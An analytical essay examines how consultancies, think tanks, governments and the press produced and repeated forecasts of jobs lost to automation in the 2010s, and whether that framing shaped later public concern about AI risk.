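Pollock and Williams called firms such as Gartner "promissory organisations", meaning intermediaries that routinely make claims about the future and help shape the markets they describe. Their later book, *How Industry Analysts Shape the Digital Future*, puts the size of the analyst industry at $6 billion and several hundred firms.

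For the 2010 study, a researcher spent almost a year with an English local council that was buying software. The council favoured a young supplier, but Gartner's analysts had never heard of the company and advised against it. Another Gartner analyst later met the supplier and was impressed, but by then some of the council's team had turned against it, and the council rejected it. Clients pay analyst firms for this kind of judgement, which can determine who wins a contract.

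Gartner took such judgements seriously. One of its analysts told Pollock and Williams that up to 17 people might review a controversial document before publication. Bold predictions about the whole industry seemed to get much less care. Pollock and Williams called them "visions let loose" because Gartner neither built on them nor defended them after launching them. Sondergaard's one-in-three forecast fits this description well.

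### Why a missed forecast costs so little

Pollock and Williams also watched a Gartner analyst review his old predictions before more than 200 people at a conference, where nobody challenged him strongly. In 1996 he had forecast that distance learning would be a mainstream activity on 80 per cent of campuses by 2001. He asked who thought this had happened, and very few people raised their hands. He then asked how many campuses had courses taught partly online, and a few more hands went up. He had also expected a new online university to have a dramatic impact. The audience laughed at the mention of it, and he replied that it had at least made university presidents think about technology.

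*Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, a chapter in a 2026 book on the technology industry, argues that forecasters face limited accountability for bold claims because the market's attention has often moved on by the time a forecast falls due. If most buyers cannot remember a striking report from the past year, few will hold a ten-year-old one against its publisher.

Forecasters may also lose more by missing a change than by exaggerating one. Jackie Fenn of Gartner introduced the "hype cycle" in 1995, a chart of how enthusiasm for a technology rises, collapses and partly recovers. She meant it to warn buyers, but also thought the serious threats to survival arose "when companies don't move soon enough". Clients who share that fear will probably forgive a false alarm more easily than a missed opportunity. According to the same chapter, failing to spot an important innovation can damage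 analysts.

Other sociologists argue instead that disappointed expectations ruin reputations. In the 2015 survey, 94 per cent of consulting buyers said that poor publications lowered their opinion of a firm, though a thorough, well-written report can still turn out wrong. Pollock and Williams offered their own view as speculation, based largely on that one conference talk.

### The other interests

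Carmakers had a more direct reason to give early dates because they needed capital. In 2017 General Motors' subsidiary Cruise promised a commercial launch at scale by 2019. In May 2018 SoftBank's investment fund agreed to put $2.25 billion into Cruise, of which $1.35 billion depended on the cars being ready for commercial service. Tesla raised more than $2 billion within weeks of Musk's promise of a million robotaxis. The timing suggests a motive, but it does not show that anyone at either company disbelieved the dates. Unlike a consultancy, Cruise could lose money by being late. SoftBank never paid the $1.35 billion, and in 2022 General Motors bought SoftBank's stake and invested that amount itself.

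Uber and Lyft were losing money in those years, and drivers received most of each fare. Both companies could therefore tell investors that driverless cars might one day make them profitable.

Think tanks on both sides of the debate had interests in it. RethinkX published the most extreme forecast for driverless cars. Of its two founders, Arbib ran a family investment office with an interest in technological disruption, and Seba wrote books and gave talks on the subject. ITIF, whose supporters included technology companies, attacked predictions of mass job losses.

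Banks publish research partly to keep clients who trade or borrow through them. Citi gave its clients reports written with Frey and Osborne and helped fund their research programme. The Bank of England had no such clients, yet its estimate of 15 million jobs at risk was among the most alarming.

Academics benefit from citations, and their universities may benefit financially. The British government distributes part of its research funding according to the effects research has outside universities, so Oxford had a financial reason to describe the 47 per cent figure as influential. That reward came later, so it does not explain the original number.

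Newspapers and sceptics both wanted readers. In February 2016 Phil Fersht complained on Horses for Sources that "declaring doom and gloom" might be the only way left for forecasters to get attention. Yet in the title of the same post he claimed that the jobs had already pretty much gone. When a reader called him too pessimistic, he conceded that the title might be a little cynical, but said "it got everyone to read it".

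### Did money make the numbers large?

If self-interest inflated the figures, commercial estimates should be higher than non-commercial estimates of the same thing. Few estimates are similar enough to compare, but PwC's used the same data as the estimates Arntz and colleagues made for the OECD.

| Share of jobs at high risk | Oxford scores applied to whole occupations | PwC | Arntz and colleagues |
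|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 47% | 38% | 9% |
| Britain | 35% | 30% | 10% |
| Germany | 59% | 35% | 12% |

PwC's figures are three or four times as high as those of Arntz and colleagues, but lower than the estimates made directly from the Oxford scores. The table therefore cannot show that commercial interest raised PwC's estimates, because the answer depends on which figures they are compared with. PwC's technical argument against the lower figures was weak evidence for its own, but that does not make the argument insincere.

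Commercial firms also disagreed widely. Forrester forecast heavy net job losses, PwC expected gains to roughly offset losses, and Gartner went from alarm to reassurance within about three years.

Firms on both sides of the argument earned money from automation. Forrester (2019) compared 13 companies that sold RPA services, including Accenture, Deloitte, KPMG and PwC. Fersht's firm, which had mocked Forrester's predictions, ranked many of the same companies in *EY, Capgemini, KPMG, TCS and Accenture lead the RPA world of services* (Horses for Sources, 2018) and had earlier run a study with KPMG.

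It is also unclear whether a seller of automation would gain more from a high or a low forecast of job losses. Executives are more likely to buy if the change looks large and close, but governments and staff are less likely to resist if it looks harmless. A forecast of large gross losses followed by a net gain suits both audiences, and McKinsey, Gartner and the World Economic Forum all published forecasts that allowed for this outcome. Self-interest could explain that pattern, but so could economic history, since earlier technologies also created jobs. Self-interest does not explain much here, because it could equally account for high figures, low figures or net gains.

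The financial interest is easier to identify for driverless cars, because investors prefer an early date. Companies did promise earlier dates than those forecast in the research literature. The two samples are too different for the gap to measure the bias, but it is still the best evidence that money affected the forecasts themselves. Even so, some people in the industry, such as Toyota's Gill Pratt, were cautious in public.

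### Which numbers people repeated

The choice of numbers is better evidence of bias. The consultancies found the 47 per cent figure useful, though they did not produce it. Source's reviewers repeatedly found it in the firms' publications, along with Gartner's figure of one job in three. By the time Tanaka spoke in December 2016, the OECD had already published its estimate of 9 per cent. That lower figure would have been a much weaker opening for a talk that went on to recommend automation software.

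People with nothing to sell also chose large figures. The BBC built an online tool from the Oxford scores, and members of Parliament repeated the figure of 15 million jobs. Source opened its review with the Oxford and Gartner figures, which it called "sensationalist". Large numbers evidently attract writers whether or not they profit from automation, so commercial interest may only have added to an existing preference. Organisations that wanted to reassure the public were selective too, as ITIF was when it singled out insurance underwriters.

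Nobody seems to have collected all the estimates from these years, sorted them by who produced them and counted how often others repeated each one. MIT Technology Review's list is too short for this and mixes different measures.

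## What did governments and the public take from all this?

Governments mostly concluded from the forecasts that workers should retrain, a policy many of them already favoured. In surveys, most people expected machines to take over many jobs, though far fewer expected to lose their own. Europeans worried about robots and jobs almost as much in 2012, a year before the Oxford study, as they did later, so the forecasts probably did not create the worry.

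### What the reports and books had in common

Between 2013 and 2018, government agencies, international organisations, think tanks and consulting firms published many documents on what they called the future of work. Schlögl, Weiss and Prainsack (2021), in *Constructing the 'Future of Work'*, analysed 195 of them, all in English, and hand-coded the problems each described, the way it framed them and the policies it recommended. In the dominant story, new technology was a prime cause of trouble in the labour market, and individual workers were mainly responsible for coping with it by improving their skills.

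The forecasts estimate technical potential and leave out employers, laws and unions, so a reader who starts from them will naturally think of changing workers' skills.

Schlögl and colleagues gave every document the same weight, regardless of whether ministers or anyone else read it. Hand coding also depends on the coders' judgement. Their results are good evidence of what institutions recommended, but not of what governments did.

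Popular books probably reached more people than policy papers. In *Automation Anxiety and Augmentation Aspiration*, Kelan (2022) examined ten such books published between 2017 and 2020, including Frey's *The Technology Trap*, one by Schwab of the World Economic Forum and one by two executives of the consulting firm Accenture. Kelan coded six line by line, then added four more, which produced no new themes.

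The fear of job loss in these books centred on work that men usually do. The books described factory workers as men who would not retrain for nursing or teaching, and gave lawyers more attention than any other profession. The economist Daniel Susskind wrote that many men would rather stay unemployed than give up an identity tied to a certain kind of job. The hopeful passages were about "augmentation", in which people and machines work together and people supply the empathy. Kelan objects that the books rarely discussed who usually does such work or who gets credit for it.

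None of the ten books was by a woman, and Kelan calls the reading of them subjective. Even so, the emphasis on men's jobs is striking, because many of the clearest job losses since then have been in telephone and clerical work, which mostly employs women.

Vicsek, who criticised expert opinion for hiding uncertainty, suggested that policymakers try "backcasting", or choosing a desirable future and working backwards to the steps that would lead there. A forecast of jobs at risk encourages the opposite approach, because it presents the future as something people must adapt to.

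### How technologists, economists and writers differed

For *Imagining the (Distant) Future of Work*, Dries, Luyckx and Rogiers collected 485 articles on the subject from the Belgian press between 2015 and 2021. They found seven competing stories, including retraining, mass job destruction, shorter working hours and environmental collapse. Technologists were the main voices in 38 per cent of the articles, writers and journalists in 27 per cent, economists in 20 per cent, and politicians and officials in only 9 per cent.

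Job destruction was the second least common of the seven stories, but it divided the groups most clearly. Articles that raised it nearly always mentioned Frey and Osborne, usually reducing their study to the claim that 47 per cent of jobs are at high risk in the next 10 to 20 years. Economists mostly rejected the idea of mass job losses and recommended retraining. Technologists also rejected it, because they expected people to work alongside machines, but writers tended to believe it.

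Two 2018 interviews in the magazine *Humo* illustrate how far apart governments and the public were. Fons Leroy, who ran the public employment service in Flanders, said that the studies had confused tasks with jobs and that others had since debunked them. The historian Philipp Blom asked what alternative there was to a basic income in a society with 40 or 50 per cent unemployment. A reader who mistook the Oxford figure for an unemployment forecast would arrive at about that number.

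Dries and colleagues then surveyed 570 people, adding policymakers and engaged citizens to the economists, technologists and writers. All five groups thought retraining and working alongside machines were the most likely futures, and job destruction among the least likely. Economists rated retraining as more likely than the other groups did, and writers rated job destruction as more likely. Dries and colleagues link these differences to personality and circumstances. Technologists scored highest on optimism and writers on distrust of other people, while economists had the jobs least at risk of automation.

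The published test statistics imply that a person's group accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in belief in job destruction, and about 8 per cent for retraining. People therefore disagreed far more within groups than between them, which weakens the paper's picture of rival "tribes".

The sample was not random either. The researchers recruited people from their own networks and from mailing lists of Belgian chief executives and journalists, according to *Can we predict the future of work?*, a summary by Esade, the Spanish business school where Rogiers teaches. Esade calls all 570 respondents experts, reduces the five groups to three and writes that personality types fitted neatly into professions. This makes the study sound more certain than it was, as many headlines had done with the Oxford paper.

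Economists and writers still disagree about automation. *Envisioning the Future of Work* (Spencer, 2026) contrasts mainstream economists, who expect technology to complement human work, with "post-work" writers, who want full automation and a world without work. Newspapers may have become more cautious. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) found in *Disappointment or hype* that three leading American dailies wrote more about everyday uses of AI than about speculative futures. The coverage was more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers. More than half of the earlier Belgian articles were about the distant future, so newspapers seem to have changed, but the two studies cover different countries and subjects.

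### The White House and the figure of 83 per cent

In February 2016 President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers used the Oxford scores in the Economic Report of the President to compare jobs at different wages. The figure was 83 per cent for jobs paying less than $20 an hour, 31 per cent for those paying $20 to $40, and 4 per cent for those paying more. In *Is This Time Different?*, a talk at a conference on AI in New York that July, the council's chairman, Jason Furman (2016), proposed to ignore the dispute between the 47 and 9 per cent estimates and to treat the scores as a "plausible but admittedly highly uncertain guess" about which occupations would come under pressure.

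The 83 per cent figure soon had three meanings. Furman's chart labels it a median probability, meaning that half the group scored above it and half below. The text of the speech describes it as the share of low-paid jobs that would come under pressure. The Washington Examiner's *White House* (2016) had already reported an "83 percent chance" that robots would take low-wage workers' jobs.

These are different claims. A median of 83 per cent means that somewhere between half and all of the low-paid group scored above the 70 per cent cut-off for high risk. The newspaper's version was further from the original, because it presented a score for technical potential as the chance that a worker would be replaced.

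Furman argued that the exact numbers mattered less than the large gap in scores between low-paid and well-paid jobs. This is a better use of the scores than adding them up, because an error that affected all of them equally would leave the ranking unchanged. But the ranking depended on the Oxford workshop's view that originality and social skills were hard to automate, and well-paid jobs tend to demand more of both. Generative AI has since weakened that assumption.

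The Daily Signal, a news site founded by the conservative Heritage Foundation, objected in *The Truth About Low-Wage Jobs and Robots* that the council's figures rested on a speculative paper. The article predicted that machines would take over some tasks and change the emphasis of people's jobs, as they had for three centuries.

Furman's biggest worry was that the United States had too little AI, because productivity growth had slowed in 30 of 31 advanced economies. He did not predict mass unemployment, but he feared that AI might repeat the pattern of recent decades, in which less educated Americans kept their jobs only by accepting lower relative pay, or stopped working. Between 1975 and 2014 the pay of workers with only a high-school diploma had fallen from more than 80 per cent of college graduates' pay to less than 60 per cent. The share of men aged 25 to 54 who were working or looking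 for work had fallen from 98 per cent in the 1950s to 88 per cent. Furman concluded that policy mattered a great deal, because other rich countries had similar technology but smaller increases in inequality.

In December 2016, Furman and four other senior officials signed a longer report, the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, which put the share of threatened jobs at 9 to 47 per cent "over the next decade or two". Only the 47 per cent estimate had originally come with a time period.

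To put the range in perspective, the officials pointed out that shrinking and closing businesses destroy about 6 per cent of American jobs every three months, while other businesses create slightly more. Even a loss of 47 per cent over ten years would average only about 1.2 per cent a quarter. The comparison is useful but too reassuring, because a cashier whose shop closes can often find the same work elsewhere, whereas automation may remove that work everywhere. The officials acknowledged that much would depend on how quickly jobs were lost and whether the workers affected could easily change occupation.

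They also wrote that research "consistently" found the threatened jobs concentrated among lower-paid and less educated workers. This agreement was weaker evidence than it sounds, because the OECD study that produced the 9 per cent figure started from the same Oxford scores.

The report also cited a paper from Accenture, a consultancy that sells AI services, for the claim that AI could double annual growth rates in 12 rich countries by 2035. A few lines later, it noted that AI had not yet had a major effect on measured productivity growth.

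The officials recommended investing in AI, educating and training Americans, and helping workers through the transition with measures such as wage insurance, higher minimum wages and stronger bargaining power. They said most of these policies would be important even without AI. The forecasts therefore gave the administration another reason for policies it already supported. The report went further than the typical document that Schlögl and colleagues describe, because it placed responsibility on government and employers as well as workers.

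The White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), a web page introducing the report on the day it was published, said that the evidence did not allow specific predictions and that AI might have no large new effects or might cause a much bigger shock. TechRadar's *Almost half of all US jobs could be taken over* (2016) put only the top of the range in its headline, although the article mentioned that the two studies differed. The Oxford Martin School (2016), where Frey and Osborne worked, announced that the White House had cited their research.

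The report came out a month before Obama left office. In March 2017 the new Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said that AI would not take American jobs for another 50 to 100 years and that the issue was not on his radar. The evidence had hardly changed in three months, so official concern evidently depended on who was in office as well as on the forecasts.

Congress did little more than discuss the subject. Its Joint Economic Committee held a hearing on robots and automation in May 2016, where Andrew McAfee testified. A 2018 bill to have the Labor Department study AI's effects on workers did not become law.

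### Britain, the World Bank, Finland and an American campaign

In Britain, members of Parliament repeated the Bank of England's estimate that 15 million jobs were at risk from automation, but the Commons committee that examined the subject mainly wanted the government to improve people's skills. The figures also became confused over time. In 2020 the New Statesman put the share of British jobs at risk at 35 per cent alongside the Bank's name, though that estimate came from Frey and Osborne's work for Deloitte.

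In October 2016 the World Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, gave a speech citing Citi and Oxford's figures for India, China and Ethiopia. Citi and Oxford had used the Bank's own data to estimate how many jobs could be automated, but Kim presented the figures as a prediction of the jobs that automation threatened. He used these higher estimates although the Bank's *World Development Report* that year had also published lower ones, which allowed for cheap labour and slow adoption. Two years later the 2019 edition, on the changing nature of work, concluded that the fear of robots taking people's jobs was on balance unfounded.

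Finland is the most cited example of a forecast that influenced a policy. In 2017 and 2018 the Finnish government paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, which they kept if they found work. The New Statesman reports that Olli Kangas, one of the chief architects of the trial, cited Frey and Osborne's study. His citation shows that the study helped to justify the trial, but not that it caused it. The trial tested whether unemployed people would be more willing to take a job if they kept their benefit, so it could not show how a country would manage with too few jobs.

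Frey opposed a universal basic income, the most radical policy that others drew from his well-known estimates. He told the magazine that replacing existing welfare with equal payments to everyone would increase inequality, and that many people value work for its own sake. He preferred a negative income tax, under which the state tops up incomes that fall below a set level. Furman, who had used Frey's estimates, made similar objections in 2016 and added that policy should not give up on keeping people in work.

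Andrew Yang, a businessman who ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020, centred his campaign on automation. He promised every American adult $1,000 a month and warned on his website that one in three American workers could lose their jobs to new technology within 12 years. That figure is close to McKinsey's highest estimate for 2030, but McKinsey's estimate was of workers who might have to change occupation, and the firm expected many new jobs.

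The figures also reached a televised debate in October 2019, when a moderator told the candidates that, according to a recent study, about a quarter of American jobs could be lost to automation in just ten years. The moderator did not name the study, but Brookings had estimated in January that a quarter of jobs had high exposure to automation "in the coming decades". If that was the source, the moderator had changed exposure into loss and shortened the period. Elizabeth Warren, one of the leading candidates, replied that bad trade policy was the main reason for lost jobs. Yang left the race after the New Hampshire primary in February 2020. He had won few votes but had made basic income much better known in the United States.

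### What people expected

Pollsters asked about automation several times in these years, and nearly always found that people worried more about jobs in general than about their own. The Pew Research Center surveyed adults in the United States, and the European Commission's Eurobarometer programme interviewed about 28,000 people across the European Union.

| Survey | Jobs in general | Respondents' own jobs |
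|---|---|---|
| Pew, United States, 2015 | 65% expected machines to do much of human work within 50 years | 80% of workers expected their job to exist in its current form in 50 years |
| Eurobarometer, March 2017 | 74% expected robots and AI to remove more jobs than they created | 44% of workers thought a machine could do at least part of their job |
| Pew, United States, May 2017 | 77% thought it realistic that machines might one day do many human jobs | 30% of workers thought machines likely to do their job within their lifetime |

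The gap may be partly wishful thinking. It may also arise because people know which parts of their own work would be hard to automate but see other people's jobs only from outside.

The answers in each row do not necessarily contradict each other, though. If machines took a fifth of all jobs, someone could reasonably call that "much" of human work, and 80 per cent of workers would still be right to expect to keep theirs. The questions also differ. Eurobarometer asked about part of a job, which helps explain why its figure for people's own jobs is higher than Pew's.

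In the 2017 Pew survey, 72 per cent of Americans were worried about a future in which machines did many human jobs and 33 per cent were enthusiastic, with some people feeling both. Only 6 per cent said they had already lost a job or had their pay or hours cut because of automation.

The public also favoured stronger measures than most governments were offering. In the same survey, 85 per cent supported limiting machines to dangerous or unhealthy work, and 60 per cent supported a guaranteed income if machines took most jobs. The questions described an extreme scenario and did not mention cost, so the answers probably overstate support for an actual policy. They still differ sharply from the policy literature, which usually recommended that workers improve their skills.

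These surveys cannot show that the forecasts caused the worry, because each one records opinions at a single moment, when people were also hearing about factory closures, watching films about robots and using self-service checkouts. Only about a quarter of the Americans Pew surveyed in 2017 said they had heard a lot about machines doing many human jobs. The popularity of the BBC's online tool does not show whether it changed anyone's opinion.

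Eurobarometer surveys suggest that the forecasts had little, if any, effect on the general worry about jobs. In 2012, about 70 per cent of Europeans already agreed that robots steal people's jobs. The share was about the same in 2014 and 72 per cent in 2017, after several years of headlines about the Oxford study and its successors. It was so high from the start that the forecasts had little room to raise it. The share with a positive view of robots fell from 70 to 61 per cent, but by 2017 the question also covered AI, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

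Experiments are better suited to finding causes, because researchers can give information to some people and not to others. The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three with American workers, reported in 2019. Workers who read about the present and future effects of automation became more convinced that it threatened American jobs, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade did not change. Years of news coverage might have had a larger effect than a short text in a survey. But the results fit what happened in these years, when most people believed that machines would take many jobs and few changed their vote because of it.

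## How did this framing shape later attention to AI risk?

The automation forecasts probably had little effect on later attention to AI risk. Public concern about AI jumped after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, years after the best-known forecasts, and then stayed level. People who worry about jobs do not seem to worry less about other dangers. But the forecasts gave some writers a reason to doubt later claims about AI.

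AI risk here means misuse, such as fraud and disinformation, and loss of control, in which AI systems act in ways that people cannot stop. Some researchers consider loss of control an existential risk, meaning that it could end in human extinction. The talk of jobs may have drawn attention away from these risks, made people readier to take them seriously, taught people to distrust warnings, or made no difference. Nobody seems to have tested these possibilities against one another, and more than one may be partly true.

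### Jobs and killer robots in the news

If the forecasts had defined the danger as lost jobs, news coverage should have focused on jobs at the expense of other harms. In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles published by American news sources between 2012 and 2020. They found 125,567 that mentioned AI and counted those containing terms typical of four ways of presenting it. The figures below for 2012 to 2019 are the total minus the 2020 count.

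| Way of presenting AI | 2012–19 | 2020 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition between countries or companies | 974 | 728 | 1,702 |
| A world without work | 387 | 301 | 688 |
| An economic gold rush | 333 | 337 | 670 |
| Killer robots | 384 | 96 | 480 |

Until 2020, AI coverage mentioned killer robots almost exactly as often as a world without work. Both peaked as a share of that coverage in 2015, when killer robots were mentioned more often. Mentions of job loss clearly outnumbered those of killer robots only in 2020, after most of the famous forecasts. Competition was mentioned far more often than either.

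The balance also varied by outlet. The *New York Times* used the killer-robot terms 121 times and the job-loss terms 79 times, while the investment site Seeking Alpha used the killer-robot terms twice and the job-loss terms 107 times.

The search terms were crude. The terms for killer robots included "existential risk" and "threat to humanity", but also "autonomous weapons" and "laws of war", so many of the articles they found were probably about weapons. The terms for a world without work included "fourth industrial revolution", the Davos slogan, which a journalist could use without mentioning lost jobs. More than 97 per cent of the AI articles fitted none of the four categories.

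In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) paid online workers to label more than 8,000 paragraphs about AI and robots from 30 years of the *New York Times*. They found that the share of AI articles mentioning loss of control had more than tripled since the 1980s. Worry about work had also grown in recent years, but it had not replaced the fear of losing control.

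They found only 231 mentions of loss of control in 30 years, and they counted a paragraph if even one of three workers gave it the label. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. The general increase in AI coverage began in late 2009, four years before the Oxford paper, so the forecasts cannot have started it.

*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) covers 399 articles published between 2009 and September 2018. The three risks that journalists mentioned most were job losses, privacy and the technology's own shortcomings. They described threats to human existence much more vaguely than job losses or misuse. The forecasts may have contributed to this difference, because a reporter could take an occupation and a percentage from the Oxford appendix but had no such appendix for loss of control. Chuan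 and colleagues did not test that explanation.

Business coverage seems to have paid less attention to risks of any kind. Of the 143 articles mainly about business and the economy, 15 discussed only risks, compared with about 32 expected if the topic had made no difference. Nearly two thirds of all the articles cited someone from a company, and 29 per cent cited a scientist. *An industry-led debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) likewise found that most articles about AI in Britain were tied to the concerns of industry.

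The evidence on policy is thinner. Schlögl and colleagues analysed 195 documents, all about the future of work, so their study cannot show whether officials neglected misuse or loss of control, which governments might have covered in other documents. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* worried instead that stories about superintelligence and science fiction might distract people from more pressing problems.

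### An afternoon in Oxford

The research on jobs and the research on extreme AI risk shared an institution. In a note on the first page of their paper, Frey and Osborne thank the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology for helping to host the workshop behind the 47 per cent figure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed that programme from 2011 to 2014, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. He also directed Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival, from 2005 until it closed in 2024.

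Frey and Osborne also thank Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg for suggestions. The three had written a paper together in 2012 about controlling an AI that only answers questions. The institute's website listed Frey and Osborne's paper among its publications.

A notice from the Future of Humanity Institute describes a workshop hosted by Frey and Osborne that was almost certainly the same one, though the notice gives neither the title nor a date. The first session was about which tasks intelligent machines would perform "10 to 20 years from now", which may be the source of the paper's "decade or two". The second lasted an hour and covered industries, ways of categorising jobs and some specific occupations. Even spent entirely on the 70 occupations that the researchers labelled, an hour would allow less than a minute for each. If the researchers examined every task, as Osborne and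 Frey later wrote, they must have done most of the work at another time.

The connection continued after the paper. The Future of Life Institute's *Policy Exchange co-organized with CSER* describes an event where Osborne shared a panel with Bostrom and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. CSER is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, also posted Osborne's slides about automation on its website.

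These documents show that people who worried about extreme risks gave the jobs study a venue and advice, but not that Bostrom influenced the 47 per cent figure or that the figure later drew attention to AI risk. The Oxford Martin School's own account, *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology*, lists both the jobs paper and Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* as selected research. It credits only the book with changing how people saw AI and its control, and says that Elon Musk went on to give $10 million for research on AI risk. The school has an interest in praising its own research, but that interest applied to the paper as much as to the book.

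Years of headlines about jobs may also have accustomed the public to taking AI seriously, but no survey followed the same people from the forecasts of the 2010s to the warnings of the 2020s.

### Failed forecasts as a reason for doubt

Some sceptics grouped warnings about AI with forecasts about jobs. In February 2016 Phil Fersht of Horses for Sources listed McKinsey's, Forrester's and Gartner's job forecasts and the Oxford figure among several "fantastical claims", along with Stephen Hawking's warning that AI might be the last event in human history. Fersht disputed the job forecasts at length but gave no reason for rejecting Hawking's warning.

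ITIF, a Washington think tank, argued in September 2022 that Frey and Osborne had been caught up in hype and had started a "techno panic". It conceded that a new AI program could generate "cool pictures", but pointed out that the program could not create a robot that lays carpet. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later. ITIF was right that AI had made little difference to manual work, but that was a poor guide to how AI would soon affect writing and office work.

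The roboticist Rodney Brooks drew a similar lesson from the missed dates for driverless cars. In his January 2021 review of those dates, he wrote that 2020 had brought no big milestones in AI, and classed GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model, among the year's "overhyped stupidities". ChatGPT ran on a successor to GPT-3. Brooks had judged the dates for cars well, but the same scepticism made him underrate language models.

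No one's reply to Brooks on this point has become well known, but cars and chatbots differ in fairly clear ways. A company cannot remove the driver until the car copes with rare situations, because one mistake can kill someone. Brooks blamed the delays partly on this "long tail". A chatbot can be useful despite frequent mistakes, because the user can check or ignore its answers. An improved model can also reach millions of people within days, whereas a taxi company has to build and maintain a fleet and get permission to operate it in each new place.

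The slow arrival of driverless cars did not predict how fast language models would improve or spread. Fast progress in language models does not prove that warnings about loss of control are right, since that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Given the record of the 2010s, it is reasonable to doubt dates from companies that profit from early ones, but not to dismiss a danger as imaginary because someone else's date for a different technology was wrong.

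It is harder to tell how far such distrust spread beyond professional sceptics. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment that the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran with 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected AI to threaten a wide range of jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a fourth was given no date. Only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggested that people may have found it more believable than the nearer dates.

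That result is weak evidence that people had learned to discount near dates. The university's article also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with the finding about 2060. Menon and Zhang did not ask whether people remembered earlier forecasts. None of the dates changed support for retraining or a basic income, which fits the results of Zhang's 2019 experiments.

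### What changed after ChatGPT

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the best series on American opinion. The share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in 2022, then rose to 52 per cent in 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since.

Concern rose 14 points in one year, which suggests a cause within that year, and ChatGPT is the obvious candidate. If the forecasts of the 2010s had been slowly changing people's minds, the increase should have been gradual. But the series starts only in 2021, so it cannot show whether the forecasts had already raised concern to 37 per cent. The question is also about AI in general, so people may have been thinking of jobs, privacy or loss of control.

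*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) uses similar reasoning to dispute a different claim, that talk of extinction led to the investment in AI. Its simpler explanation, which does not depend on the automation forecasts, is that ChatGPT attracted interest and investment, and the faster development that followed made people more concerned about existential risk.

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement, reported in the press, that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It seems to have had a limited effect on the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the statement, an open letter calling for a pause, and an international summit at Bletchley Park. Searches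 for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

Others think funding drew attention to the risk of extinction. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* names three billionaires as the funders behind hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. The article is hostile to those organisations, and funding alone would not make the public listen. But its explanation, like the one based on ChatGPT, does not depend on anything consultancies published.

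### Does one worry push out another?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments on this question, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants in the treatment groups saw five headlines with their opening text, about either AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines differed in content but not in tone.

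Headlines about AI catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. It did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. Across the groups, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

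The results discussed in the article cover only how talk of extinction affects concern about present harms. Testing the explanation that job forecasts crowded out concern about other dangers would require the reverse experiment, which would measure whether reading about lost jobs makes people care less about loss of control. A reader commenting on *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post about the study, pointed out that the one result does not imply the other. Reading five headlines in a few minutes may also affect people differently from years of news.

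The same post quotes Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, who said he had been wrong to argue that talk of extinction was a distraction. He thought the argument had failed both for individual opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi had studied, and for the advocacy groups that influence policy, because people working on AI safety and on AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts, for example over President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review article, is more cautious about institutions. It accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

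When Clearer Thinking asked people about 16 AI concerns, those worried about lost jobs also tended to worry about the rest. Two statistical tests suggested that the answers could be treated as one overall level of concern. This does not show that one worry causes another, because a generally anxious or distrustful person may report high concern about everything.

Some campaigners now want to use people's fear of losing their jobs to win support for action on larger risks. In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues, who wanted a strategy for campaigning, showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI and asked them to choose the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. The method compares messages with one another, so it can't show that people thought extinction unimportant. The researchers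 have not yet shown that people drawn in by concern about jobs go on to support measures against loss of control.

Participants in their focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to jobs with political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. The policy documents of the 2010s had mostly put the responsibility on individuals too. The documents need not have caused this belief, since many people would reach it on their own, but the belief may limit how much campaigners can achieve by talking about jobs.

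### Where job loss ranks now

Job loss is near the top of most lists of worries about AI, though its place depends on which other worries pollsters include. The Reuters/Ipsos figures below come from Futurism and from Trippenbach and colleagues. The Anthropic figures, from a survey of about 52,000 Americans, come from The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent*.

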